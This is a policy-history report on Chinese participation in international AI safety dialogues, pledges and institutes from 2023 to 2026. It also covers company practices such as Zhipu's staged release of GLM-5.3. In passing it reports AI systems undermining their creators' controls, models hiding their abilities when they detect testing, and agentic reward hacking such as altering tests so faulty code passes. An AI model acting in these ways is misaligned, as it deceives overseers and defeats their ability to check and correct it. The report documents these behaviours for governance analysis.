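The scientists held their fourth meeting in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award and Nobel Prize winner, attended and signed the meeting's statement. The signatories wrote that some existing systems showed both the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", a danger the scientists had warned about earlier, and gave examples and case studies.

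They wanted governments to require evaluations before a model's release, including attempts by testers to make it misbehave, and monitoring before and after release. They repeated the call for red lines but added that these must be verifiable and that an international body should coordinate standards and checks. They also asked for research into systems that are safe by design, so that developers would not have to add safeguards to a finished model. Afterwards they took the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

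The London meeting took place at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full statement in English and Chinese. The signatories predicted that within a year, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would have some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They reported that frontier systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

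Their requests were far more detailed than before. On cyberattacks, they asked governments and developers to agree on capability levels that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to put them in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Developers would give trusted defenders access to a dangerous model first, so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. China, the United States and other leading AI countries would each build the capacity to test models and share signs of attacks with one another.

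On biology, the signatories wanted compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which someone could use to build a pathogen. Authorities would get early access to models that might help with a biological attack so they could test them, under graded rules like those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Until better defences existed, only vetted users would have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities and data.

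The recommendations on open-weight models, which anyone can download, matter most for China because many leading Chinese companies release their models this way. The signatories considered delayed release "particularly important" for open-weight models and wanted developers to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. By signing, Yao and Zhang supported constraints on a practice that a Chinese vice-minister had defended at Bletchley. In September 2026, Concordia AI was still asking whether it was safe for China to open-source its best models.

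The English and Chinese versions of the London statement differ in a few places. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English version, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the official Chinese translation. A footnote in the English version defines non-state actors as people and groups outside government with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese footnote defines them as actors without a government's authorisation. The different numbers look like a mistake, but the different definitions would matter in a treaty. For example, they could affect whether the treaty covered hackers whom a government tolerates but has not authorised.

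Between 2023 and 2026 the agenda moved from the general danger of uncontrolled AI to attacks that could happen within months. In London, loss of control came near the end, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead". Advances in AI explain much of the change. The Beijing signatories had wanted to prohibit systems capable of deception or cyberattacks, and developers later reported that they had built both within about two years.

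The new emphasis also makes it easier for Beijing and Washington to cooperate, because criminals and terrorists threaten both countries and neither government has to admit that its own developers are the danger. But better protected power grids and DNA screening would do little to stop an AI system from undermining its developers' controls, which had been the main worry in Shanghai nine months earlier.

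### The Chinese signatories

The table counts only people who held a post at an institution in mainland China, so it leaves out Chinese researchers at foreign universities. It lists Fu Ying under Tsinghua, although IDAIS gives no affiliation for her. It also lists Tang Jie under Tsinghua, although he was chief scientist of Zhipu AI as well. IDAIS's list for Venice omits Zhang Ya-Qin, but FAR.AI's page marks him as a signatory, and Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) confirms that he took part.

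| Meeting | Tsinghua's share | Tsinghua signatories | Other Chinese signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 2 of 4 (50%) | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences); Zhang Hongjiang (BAAI) |
| Beijing, 2024 | 4 of 13 (31%) | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying | Zeng Yi; Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan (BAAI); Yang Yaodong (Peking University); Zhang Peng (Zhipu AI); Li Hang (ByteDance); Tian Tian (RealAI); Edward Tian (China Broadband Capital) |
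| Venice, 2024 | 6 of 12 (50%) | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Fu, He Tianxing, Tang Jie | Zeng Yi; Zhang Hongjiang, Wang Zhongyuan (BAAI); Yang Yaodong (Peking University); Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao (Shanghai AI Lab) |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 6 of 15 (40%) | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Fu, He Tianxing, Xu Wei | Wei Kai, Hu Naying (CAICT); Lu Chaochao, Fu Jie (Shanghai AI Lab); Gao Qiqi, Pan Xudong (Fudan University); Zhu Yibo (StepFun); Tian Tian (RealAI); Brian Tse (Concordia AI) |
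| London, 2026 | No full count | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, at least | No full count |

Tsinghua accounted for 18 of the 44 Chinese signatures (41%) at the first four meetings. Its share was lowest in Beijing, where the hosts brought in BAAI's leaders and several businesspeople. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, attended the meeting his lab co-hosted but is not listed as a signatory.

### Traces in official texts

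Zhang Ya-Qin, a founder of the series, has made the largest claim for the dialogues' influence. After the Venice meeting, he said that many governments, "including China", had used the statements as a reference for their policies and regulations, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). He did not name any of these policies.

Some official Chinese language resembles the scientists' demands. MIRI quotes a Chinese statement that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", which is close to the Oxford call for shutdown procedures. But similar wording is weak evidence that the scientists influenced officials. Premier Li Qiang spoke of "red lines" at Davos in January 2024, two months before the phrase became the theme of the Beijing meeting, so the scientists may have chosen it partly because Chinese leaders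 were already using it.

TC260, the national standards committee, issued the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* describes the framework's treatment of frontier risks as substantial. Its list of dangers overlaps with the red lines that scientists proposed in Beijing six months earlier. The scientists wanted to ban systems that pose these dangers, whereas the committee treated the dangers as risks to manage.

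The demand for a global body to verify red lines has had less success. In July 2025, the month of the fourth dialogue, Li called for a global governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Such a framework could one day include verification, but he did not mention it there.

Singer and colleagues suggest that the influence was more indirect. They argue that prominent Chinese figures made AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China by joining international forums and signing foreign statements on extinction risk, although it ranked below economic growth. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the risks of AI in biology. Regulators could have taken those concerns from many sources by then.

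### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work. The governments at Bletchley commissioned it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) explains that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to an advisory panel for the latest edition. More than 100 experts contributed, and they had full discretion over the content.

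Chinese experts have both advised on the report and helped write it. China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the panel for the first edition, and Zhang Ya-Qin is among the senior advisers to the 2026 edition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI joined the writing team for the first edition, according to the Carnegie Council, an American ethics organisation. Ng is less well known than Zeng or Zhang but may have had the more important role, because a writer has more control over the text than an adviser who comments on a draft.

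Contributors to the report have to agree on what the evidence supports, including where it is thin or disputed, but unlike signatories of an IDAIS statement, they do not have to agree on what governments should do about it. That makes it easier for a Chinese government nominee to take part, since nothing in the report obliges Beijing to test or restrict a model. The report does not show whether China would accept, for example, outside audits.

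### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government invited researchers to agree on which AI safety problems most need research. It held meetings in April 2025 and May 2026, and each produced an edition of the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities.

The 2025 edition divided the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. Participants included Huang Minlie and Rongwu Xu of Tsinghua. In 2026 the contributors added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also wrote a companion report on AI agents, with ten principles that include limiting what an agent can access, keeping records of its actions and being able to interrupt it.

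The 2026 edition's 14-member steering committee included five Chinese participants: Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin, Yao, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Oskar Galeev, also of Concordia, was one of three lead writers. Chris Meserole, who had helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, represented the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on the steering committee.

The general list of contributors is more varied than any list of IDAIS signatories. It includes at least 14 people from mainland Chinese organisations, of whom only Xu Wei is from Tsinghua. Four are from the Shanghai AI Lab, two are from CAICT, and Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and RealAI have one each. The list also includes people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

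Companies have good reason to join. The contributors only had to agree on research questions, and they left out areas that involve sensitive intellectual property. They described the result as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". It contains no rules for companies and no commitment to fund the research.

Even so, the research agenda shows how much work the IDAIS demands would need. Contributors listed defining clear, practical red lines as a research priority, more than two years after the Beijing signatories had asked governments to enforce such lines. They also wanted tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, since it may then hide what it can do. Without those tests, a regulator could not tell whether a developer had met the standard of proof proposed in Venice.

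### Whether the signatories speak for anyone else

The same few names appear on most of these documents. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Fu, Xue, Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang accounted for 20 of the 44 Chinese signatures at the first four IDAIS meetings. All six are senior, well connected abroad and known for their interest in AI risk. A foreign reader could easily mistake their agreement for the opinion of Chinese AI researchers in general, or even of the government.

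The laboratories that build China's frontier models have a much smaller presence. Only four of the 44 signatures came from people with posts at Zhipu, ByteDance or StepFun. DeepSeek, whose January 2025 model made it the best-known Chinese developer, is missing from the first four IDAIS lists and from the 2026 Singapore list. No one from a Chinese ministry signed at any of the first four meetings. The Chinese signatories closest to a ministry were Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, an institute that belongs to the industry ministry. By contrast, Ong Chen Hui, a senior Singapore government official, signed in Venice.

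In their published accounts, the organisers respond to a somewhat different objection, that nobody with power is listening. They say that scientists took the statements to senior officials and executives in Beijing and Shanghai and to policymakers in Venice, and they quote Zhang on how governments have used them. On this view, the signatories do not need to represent Chinese institutions as long as those institutions will listen to them. The claim of access is credible, given Fu's and Xue's positions. But the organisers do not name the officials or report their private comments, so outsiders cannot judge how far the access led to action.

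The lists are also less closed than the objection implies, since 14 of the 25 Chinese people who signed at the first four meetings did so only once. The Western signatories are no more representative. Sam Bowman of Anthropic was the only employee of a leading American developer on those four lists, and Bengio and Russell cannot make commitments for the US government, just as Yao and Xue cannot make them for China's.

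A more representative group would probably have signed something weaker. A ministry official would have needed permission to endorse compulsory audits or a ban on certain systems, and a company engineer would have had to consider their employer's next release.

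## 2024 to 2026: Safety pledges by Chinese companies

Few Chinese company employees have signed the scientists' statements, but several companies have made their own safety pledges. The first international pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came out of the Seoul summit. On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to it. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among them, and the UK government (2024) highlighted its participation when publicising the agreement.

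### What a company promised at Seoul

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. Under the commitments, whose full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company decides what level of severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose that threshold and gives examples. It assesses its models against the threshold before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also describes the safeguards that would keep the risk below the threshold. If no safeguard is good enough, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

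For example, a company might decide that none of its models may help an untrained person make a pathogen. It would have to test for that ability and say in advance what it would do if a model had it. Outsiders could then compare the company's conduct with its published rule, which is the main value of a framework because the commitments are voluntary, with no inspector or penalty.

The text also gives companies a lot of discretion. They set their own thresholds, so a company with lax ones can comply easily. They may withhold information that is commercially sensitive or would increase the risk, though they should still share it with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Zhipu, a Chinese company, could therefore comply fully while telling Chinese officials much more than it tells British or American officials.

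The commitments apply only to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones available. In 2024 a Chinese developer could plausibly have said it had no such model, but Zhipu could hardly say so by August 2026, when its GLM-5.3 scored 60 on a widely used index of model capability. That score put it level with leading American models, according to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

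### Three Chinese signatories and no frameworks

The organisers wanted more Chinese companies to sign and approached several before the summit, Singer (2025) reported in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. He therefore doubted that the companies had stayed away for lack of interest, and hoped that more would sign in time for the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025).

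None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025. By March 2025, about a month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one, according to a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named six that had not: Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, the American company Inflection, France's Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI on its devices. The total was still 12 in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published in December 2025. One of the three Chinese companies may have published a framework since then.

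Nine of the 11 American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the six from other countries outside China and none of the three from China. These numbers are small, and Mistral, a leading European developer, also failed to publish one, so the problem is not specific to China. Signatories everywhere seem to face few consequences for missing the deadline.

Publishing a safety framework lets outsiders examine it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria. Outsiders cannot assess Zhipu or MiniMax in this way without a published framework.

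However, a company that publishes a framework is not necessarily careful. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. xAI had published a draft framework, Mistral had signed at Seoul but published nothing, and DeepSeek had never signed. Anthropic received the highest grade. The institute concluded that poor safety was a global problem, not a regional one.

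### The Chinese pledge of December 2024

In December 2024, CAICT announced that 17 companies had signed a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that the industry ministry guides and CAICT runs day to day, organised the pledge. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) names Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signatories, and Singer adds DeepSeek. According to Singer, 16 of the 17 had not signed the Seoul pledge. Zhipu was then the only Chinese company that had signed at Seoul, so it must have signed both pledges.

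The two pledges have much in common, including some identical wording. Singer thinks the Chinese drafters drew directly on the Seoul text.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on severe risk | Company sets thresholds and halts a model that would exceed them | No thresholds |
| Testing | Internal and external teams try to make models misbehave | Similar testing for severe threats |
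| Internal organisation | Assigned roles, responsibilities and resources | Teams for safety and risk management |
| Data and infrastructure | Security for unreleased models | Wider duties to protect data and critical infrastructure |
| Openness about models | Public safety framework; reports on capabilities and limitations | Reports on capabilities and limitations |
| Open-source releases | No separate clause | Appropriate safety measures |
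| Research | Risks to society | Frontier safety, including AI agents and robots |

The first row matters most because a company can meet the Chinese commitments by setting up a team, testing its models and describing what they can do, without saying what result would make it stop. Singer suggests that Beijing was reluctant to promote red lines while it was trying to reassure technology companies after the regulatory crackdown of the pandemic years. That is plausible, although Chinese leaders were themselves talking about red lines at the time. They may have found it easier to endorse the general idea than to have Alibaba or Baidu write down a specific limit.

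The Chinese pledge is stronger than the Seoul pledge on open-source releases, and several of its signatories publish their models for anyone to download. The Seoul signatories promised only to protect unreleased models. But the Chinese pledge's open-source clause commits companies to "appropriate" measures, and each company decides what those are.

Singer views the separate Chinese pledge more favourably than some foreign observers might, who could see it as a way to avoid the international one. He argues that Beijing often launches its own version of a foreign idea first, because a policy needs Chinese roots to be legitimate at home, and later moves closer to the international version. He cites the Global AI Governance Initiative, which preceded the Bletchley Declaration. The companies have mostly not followed this pattern so far. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments two months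 after the Chinese pledge, but Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek did not.

The pledge may matter more for Chinese regulation. In 2019 and 2020, working groups in the same alliance drew up recommendations and a voluntary industry pledge, which became a basis for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If officials use the 2024 commitments in the same way, Chinese developers could face compulsory safety testing for severe threats. A company that ignores a ministry-backed pledge also risks antagonizing officials who have power over its business, a risk Mistral and Inflection did not face when they ignored the Seoul deadline.

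### The 2025 version and DeepSeek

On 26 July 2025, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, released an expanded pledge at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, with representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Lab and a second industry ministry think tank. CnAISDA, China's AI safety network, hosted the session. The pledge's official English title is the "China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework", since *anquan* means both "security" and "safety".

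The first five commitments, on teams, testing, data, infrastructure and transparency, stayed the same. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes two changes. The sixth commitment, originally about research, now also covers preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings. The drafters did not define frontier risks and removed the earlier references to agents and robots. In a new seventh commitment, companies pledge to take part in international dialogues on AI safety and share their experience of managing risk.

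Concordia reported that five more companies had signed the pledge: Honor and Vivo, which make phones; ZTE, which makes telecoms equipment; and Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, which are best known for cybersecurity. These companies use or protect AI systems, but none is an important developer of frontier models.

The pledge gained five companies in its second round but may have lost DeepSeek. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek and some other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from that round, but Concordia described the five newcomers as joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek. Both accounts could be right if the pledge's website kept the names of companies that had signed only the first version. DeepSeek's absence is so far weak evidence that it had turned against the pledge, and neither source quotes the company on the subject.

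CAICT also published summaries of 43 practices that companies were using to carry out the commitments. Concordia found them fairly generic, with little detail about any individual company. A reader might learn that companies test their models for dangerous abilities, but not which abilities a particular company found or what it did about them. In its announcement, reproduced by Secrss (2025), CAICT said that it would next promote the pledge through disclosure and "testing and verification". Verification would improve on both pledges, because each company is currently the main judge of its own compliance.

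### The record of nine companies

The table shows what nine leading Chinese companies have signed and attended. A year in the Chinese pledges column means that a source names the company as a signatory or, in Zhipu's case, implies that it signed. AI Frontiers named only DeepSeek as missing in 2025, so it is unclear which other 2024 signatories were missing. The framework column follows METR's December 2025 count. "No IDAIS signature" refers to the first four meetings, from 2023 to 2025. "Singapore" means that an employee contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

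| Company | Summit attendance | Seoul pledge | Chinese pledges | Published risk framework | Scientists' meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Probably not invited to Bletchley | No | Not established | None | IDAIS Beijing; Singapore |
| Tencent | Bletchley | No | 2024 | None | No IDAIS signature |
| Baidu | Invited to Bletchley; did not attend | No | 2024 | None | No IDAIS signature |
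| Alibaba | Bletchley | No | 2024 | None | Singapore |
| Huawei | Probably not invited to Bletchley | No | 2024 | None | Singapore |
| Zhipu | Not established | 2024 | 2024 | None | IDAIS Beijing and Venice |
| Moonshot | Not established | No | Not established | None | No IDAIS signature |
| MiniMax | Not established | 2025 | Not established | None | No IDAIS signature |
| DeepSeek | Not established | No | 2024; 2025 disputed | None | No IDAIS signature; not in Singapore |

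Zhipu has engaged the most with foreigners, which fits its origins in a Tsinghua laboratory. The four older technology giants, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, all signed the domestic pledge but not the Seoul one. Baidu had belonged to the US-led Partnership on AI until 2020. DeepSeek has been the least involved in foreign meetings, though foreign governments talk about it more than any other Chinese developer.

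### What companies did in 2026

Companies can also take safety precautions without pledging to do so. In August 2026 Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, delayed a model's release for safety reasons. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no earlier delay of this kind by a Chinese laboratory, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

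#### Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. The weights are the files that let anyone run and modify a model. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, while Zhipu tested it and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu also offered to scan open-source software for flaws. Zhipu released the weights on 28 August.

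The concern was justified. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, it scored 54.4, more than twice its predecessor's 24.4 but well below the American models' 78.0 and 76.5. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu wrote that this capability had "developed faster than we expected", although it had trained the model on cyber tasks to make it better at finding vulnerabilities.

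Zhipu's procedure resembles the delayed release and early access for defenders that the London declaration had called for four months earlier, though it is unknown whether Zhipu had the declaration in mind. Zhipu did not follow the declaration's call to agree on capability levels in advance. It set a two-week delay at the start, kept to it, and did not say what finding would have made it wait longer. The model card gives benchmark scores and detailed test settings but no results from the safety evaluation.

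The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic were stricter. They require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cyber work, and this restriction has no end date, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people used GLM-5.3 once they had the weights. Li Zixuan, the company's head of Z.ai, said that the licence required a security review only from companies with annual revenue above $10 billion that wanted to offer the model as a service. DeepLearning.AI describes the licence as MIT, a standard open licence with no such condition, but under either description a small criminal group would face no review.

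Zhipu defends open release by arguing that defenders need strong models too. Axios gives the example of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and used Zhipu's previous model to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after American models had refused to help. Defenders clearly benefit from models that do not refuse legitimate work, which supports giving them generous access. But this does not show that two weeks is enough time for them to fix what the model can find.

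#### Moonshot's limits on Kimi

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data and exercises to make it less dangerous, while keeping general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It still scored higher than Moonshot's previous model.

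This approach suits open-weight models, because teaching a model a skill it never learned takes more data, computing power and expertise than removing its safeguards. The London signatories had recommended the same method for dangerous biological knowledge. But a drop of 9.5 percentage points is modest, and an attacker could still do a lot with a model that passes four-fifths of such tests.

Moonshot also came closer than Zhipu to stating a limit, saying it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". But this limit rises whenever another developer releases a better hacking model, allowing Moonshot to release a more dangerous model without breaking its rule. Under the Seoul commitments, a company would have to decide what risks it considered intolerable regardless of what its competitors had done. Moonshot never signed them, so it adopted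 its rule voluntarily, and the rule is more specific than any that the three Chinese signatories had published by December 2025.

It may also have had a regulatory motive. A week earlier, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. A company that wants foreigners to download its models has good reason to show Beijing that the models are not hacking tools.

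#### ByteDance and DeepSeek

TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (August 2026) reported that ByteDance had created a top-level department for AI data and safety, equal in rank to the company's Chinese video app, Douyin, and its model development team, Seed. The department's head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

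The department's rank could give safety staff more influence over product teams. But the department reportedly grew out of a data team set up in 2023, and TechNode lists its work as finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. Good data can make a model safer, as Moonshot's filtering did, but preparing data is different from testing whether a model deceives its developers. TechNode does not report that the new department runs such tests or can delay a release.

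DeepSeek's published safety work has drawn less attention abroad than its models. In October 2026, Concordia AI covered how the company reduces "agentic reward hacking", in which an AI agent earns a high score in training without doing the task properly, for instance by changing a test so that faulty code passes. Reward hacking is relevant to loss of control because an agent that learns to satisfy its overseers by cheating is hard to supervise. DeepSeek would have a commercial reason to work on the problem even if it had no interest in catastrophic risk, because customers also dislike agents that cheat.

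The formal pledges had little to do with these cases. Zhipu broke its promise to publish a framework but delayed a dangerous model, while Moonshot took precautions without having signed at Seoul. Both responded to cyberattacks, which can harm customers and embarrass a developer within weeks. There is much less evidence of Chinese companies changing a release because of biological misuse or loss of control.

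### Why companies take part less than scholars

A professor can gain standing from attending a foreign safety meeting, but a company has to consider what it would gain by sending someone. Within China, companies' incentives to work on safety come largely from regulators. After the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that China's frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules, which they already find burdensome, and not as a research priority of their own.

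Regulation also affects which safety problems Chinese companies work on. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant information security and control of content. A Chinese company may therefore employ many people to keep its chatbot away from politically sensitive subjects and few to study whether an agent could escape supervision. Foreign meetings are mostly about the second problem, so the companies have fewer suitable people to send. The regulator has begun to consider loss of control, and company priorities could change if it sets requirements.

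It is hard to tell how few people work on such risks. The first Chinese commitment is to have a safety team, but the practices CAICT collected are too general to show how large any company's team is or what its members are allowed to decide.

Chinese laboratories also told Graylin that American chip controls made safety worse. They argued that a company short of computing power will use what it has for training and cut back on testing. This argument has some merit, because a thorough evaluation of an AI agent can involve many long runs. But it does not explain the missing frameworks, since writing down a threshold takes staff time and a difficult decision, with hardly any computing power.

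Commercial secrecy, similarly, better explains why a company would publish a framework with little detail than why it would publish none. Chinese developers have reason to be secretive, because few Chinese customers pay for text-based AI, competition has driven many developers out of the market, and a detailed safety report could help a rival. But American companies have secrets too, and most American signatories still published a framework. The Seoul text also allows companies to leave out sensitive details.

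Companies are also more exposed politically because they need the regulator to approve their products, and Baidu's absence from Bletchley may be an example of the resulting caution. Foreign business may make them more willing to take part. Graylin and his colleagues report that Chinese laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, where a credible safety record could help them win customers.

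#### The Entity List

American sanctions give companies another reason to keep their distance. In January 2025 the United States added Zhipu to its Entity List, less than a month before Zhipu's framework was due in Paris. It added BAAI, the state-backed laboratory, in March. The United States generally lists organisations it links to foreign military activity, and restricts trade with them and technology transfers to them by anyone under American jurisdiction.

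The list does not forbid conversation. But as AI Frontiers points out, the line between what is allowed and what is not is unclear for a technical subject such as AI, and a listing is bound to discourage contact. An American researcher can discuss the dangers of AI with someone from Zhipu, for example, but may need a lawyer's advice before sharing testing software. A listing can therefore make it awkward to invite the organisations that would be most useful in a technical exchange.

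The listing may be why nobody from BAAI signed the statement from the scientists' meeting in Shanghai four months later. Another possible reason is that BAAI was not a host of that meeting.

Sanctions are a weaker explanation for the broken Seoul pledge. Zhipu had eight months to write its framework before the United States listed it, and it would not have needed an American partner to publish one on its own website. The listing also did not deter every Chinese company, since MiniMax and 01.AI joined the commitments about three weeks later. Zhipu might still have seen less reason to keep a promise to a group of mostly Western companies and governments when the most powerful of those governments had just sanctioned it, but no public statement from Zhipu shows this reasoning.

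Graylin and colleagues found in Shanghai that export controls and sanctions lists had replaced tariffs as the main complaint. The gesture their Chinese contacts requested most often was removing companies from the lists. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against designations they consider unjustified, while Huawei has accepted that its designation is permanent.

Graylin proposes that Washington try removing a few companies that do not do sensitive work, with conditions attached and the option to reverse the decision. Sceptics object that the United States would give up real leverage in return for goodwill. Their objection would be weaker if one condition were a published safety framework with clear thresholds, because Washington could then check each company's next release against it.

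## 2025 and 2026: The Paris summit and China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

Companies that make safety pledges are usually the main judges of whether they have kept them. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, partly so that governments would have their own test results. A year later, ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a member and had no obvious institute to represent it.

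DigiChina reported three explanations that observers were discussing in private. Chinese agencies may have been slow to create an unfamiliar kind of body, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute that was then not invited. More than one could be true, since officials who expected a snub would have had little reason to hurry a difficult decision about which institution should represent China.

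### The candidates

Several institutions could have filled the role. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey published a month before the network first met, compared their work with the three main functions of the British and American institutes: technical research (including model tests), standards, and cooperation at home and abroad. It recommended the first five institutions in the table for particular kinds of work. The sixth, Zeng Yi's Beijing institute, had only just opened.

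| Candidate | What it could offer a foreign institute | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Independent tests of companies' AI since 2018; influence over industry | Some tests enforce official ideas of public morality |
| Shanghai AI Lab | A widely used testing platform; tests for dangerous knowledge | Builds models itself; few foreign projects by 2024 |
| TC260 | Safety standards and a risk framework | Covers many technologies, so only some members know AI safety |
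| I-AIIG at Tsinghua | Policy research; contacts with foreign experts and Chinese officials | Does no technical testing |
| BAAI | Conferences with foreign safety researchers; a testing platform | Some tests protect the Party's image |
| Zeng Yi's Beijing institute | Model tests and a director well known abroad | New, and serves a city government |

The political content of Chinese tests would complicate any technical partnership. BAAI's FlagEval platform checks whether a model produces material useful for cyberattacks, which any foreign institute would recognise as a safety test. It also checks whether the model "maliciously slanders the CCP". A foreign institute could compare results on the first test and ignore the second, but it would have little use for a single safety score that combined them.

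Singer and colleagues found several groups apparently bidding to become the national institute, and websites whose operators claimed to represent one. In June 2024, after the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a national institute at BAAI's conference, several Chinese panellists welcomed it. The next month, the Party's Third Plenum, a leadership meeting that set policy for the following five years, called for a system to supervise AI safety. Shanghai opened a body with "AI safety" in its name that July, and Beijing opened Zeng's in September.

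In September 2024, Zeng showed an audience at the United Nations a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. The name is a literal translation of the Chinese name under which CnAISDA appeared five months later. Zeng's employer, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, became a member of CnAISDA, but his Beijing institute did not.

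### The Paris summit

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Xi sent Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, a member of the Politburo, as his special representative. Zhang far outranked the vice-minister who had gone to Bletchley, but Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*, written by an attendee, described the government delegation as low-key.

At Davos, three weeks before the Paris summit, Ding Xuexiang, the Standing Committee member in charge of science policy, called uncontrolled competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a very likely but neglected danger. He compared safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver cannot accelerate with confidence. AI Safety in China pointed out that senior officials seldom use the phrase "gray rhino" and that, in finance, it had tended to accompany government action. Ding also had an interest in describing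 competition as the danger, since American export controls were a large part of the competition China faced.

More than 60 signatories, including China, the European Union, India, Japan and Singapore, endorsed the summit's final statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

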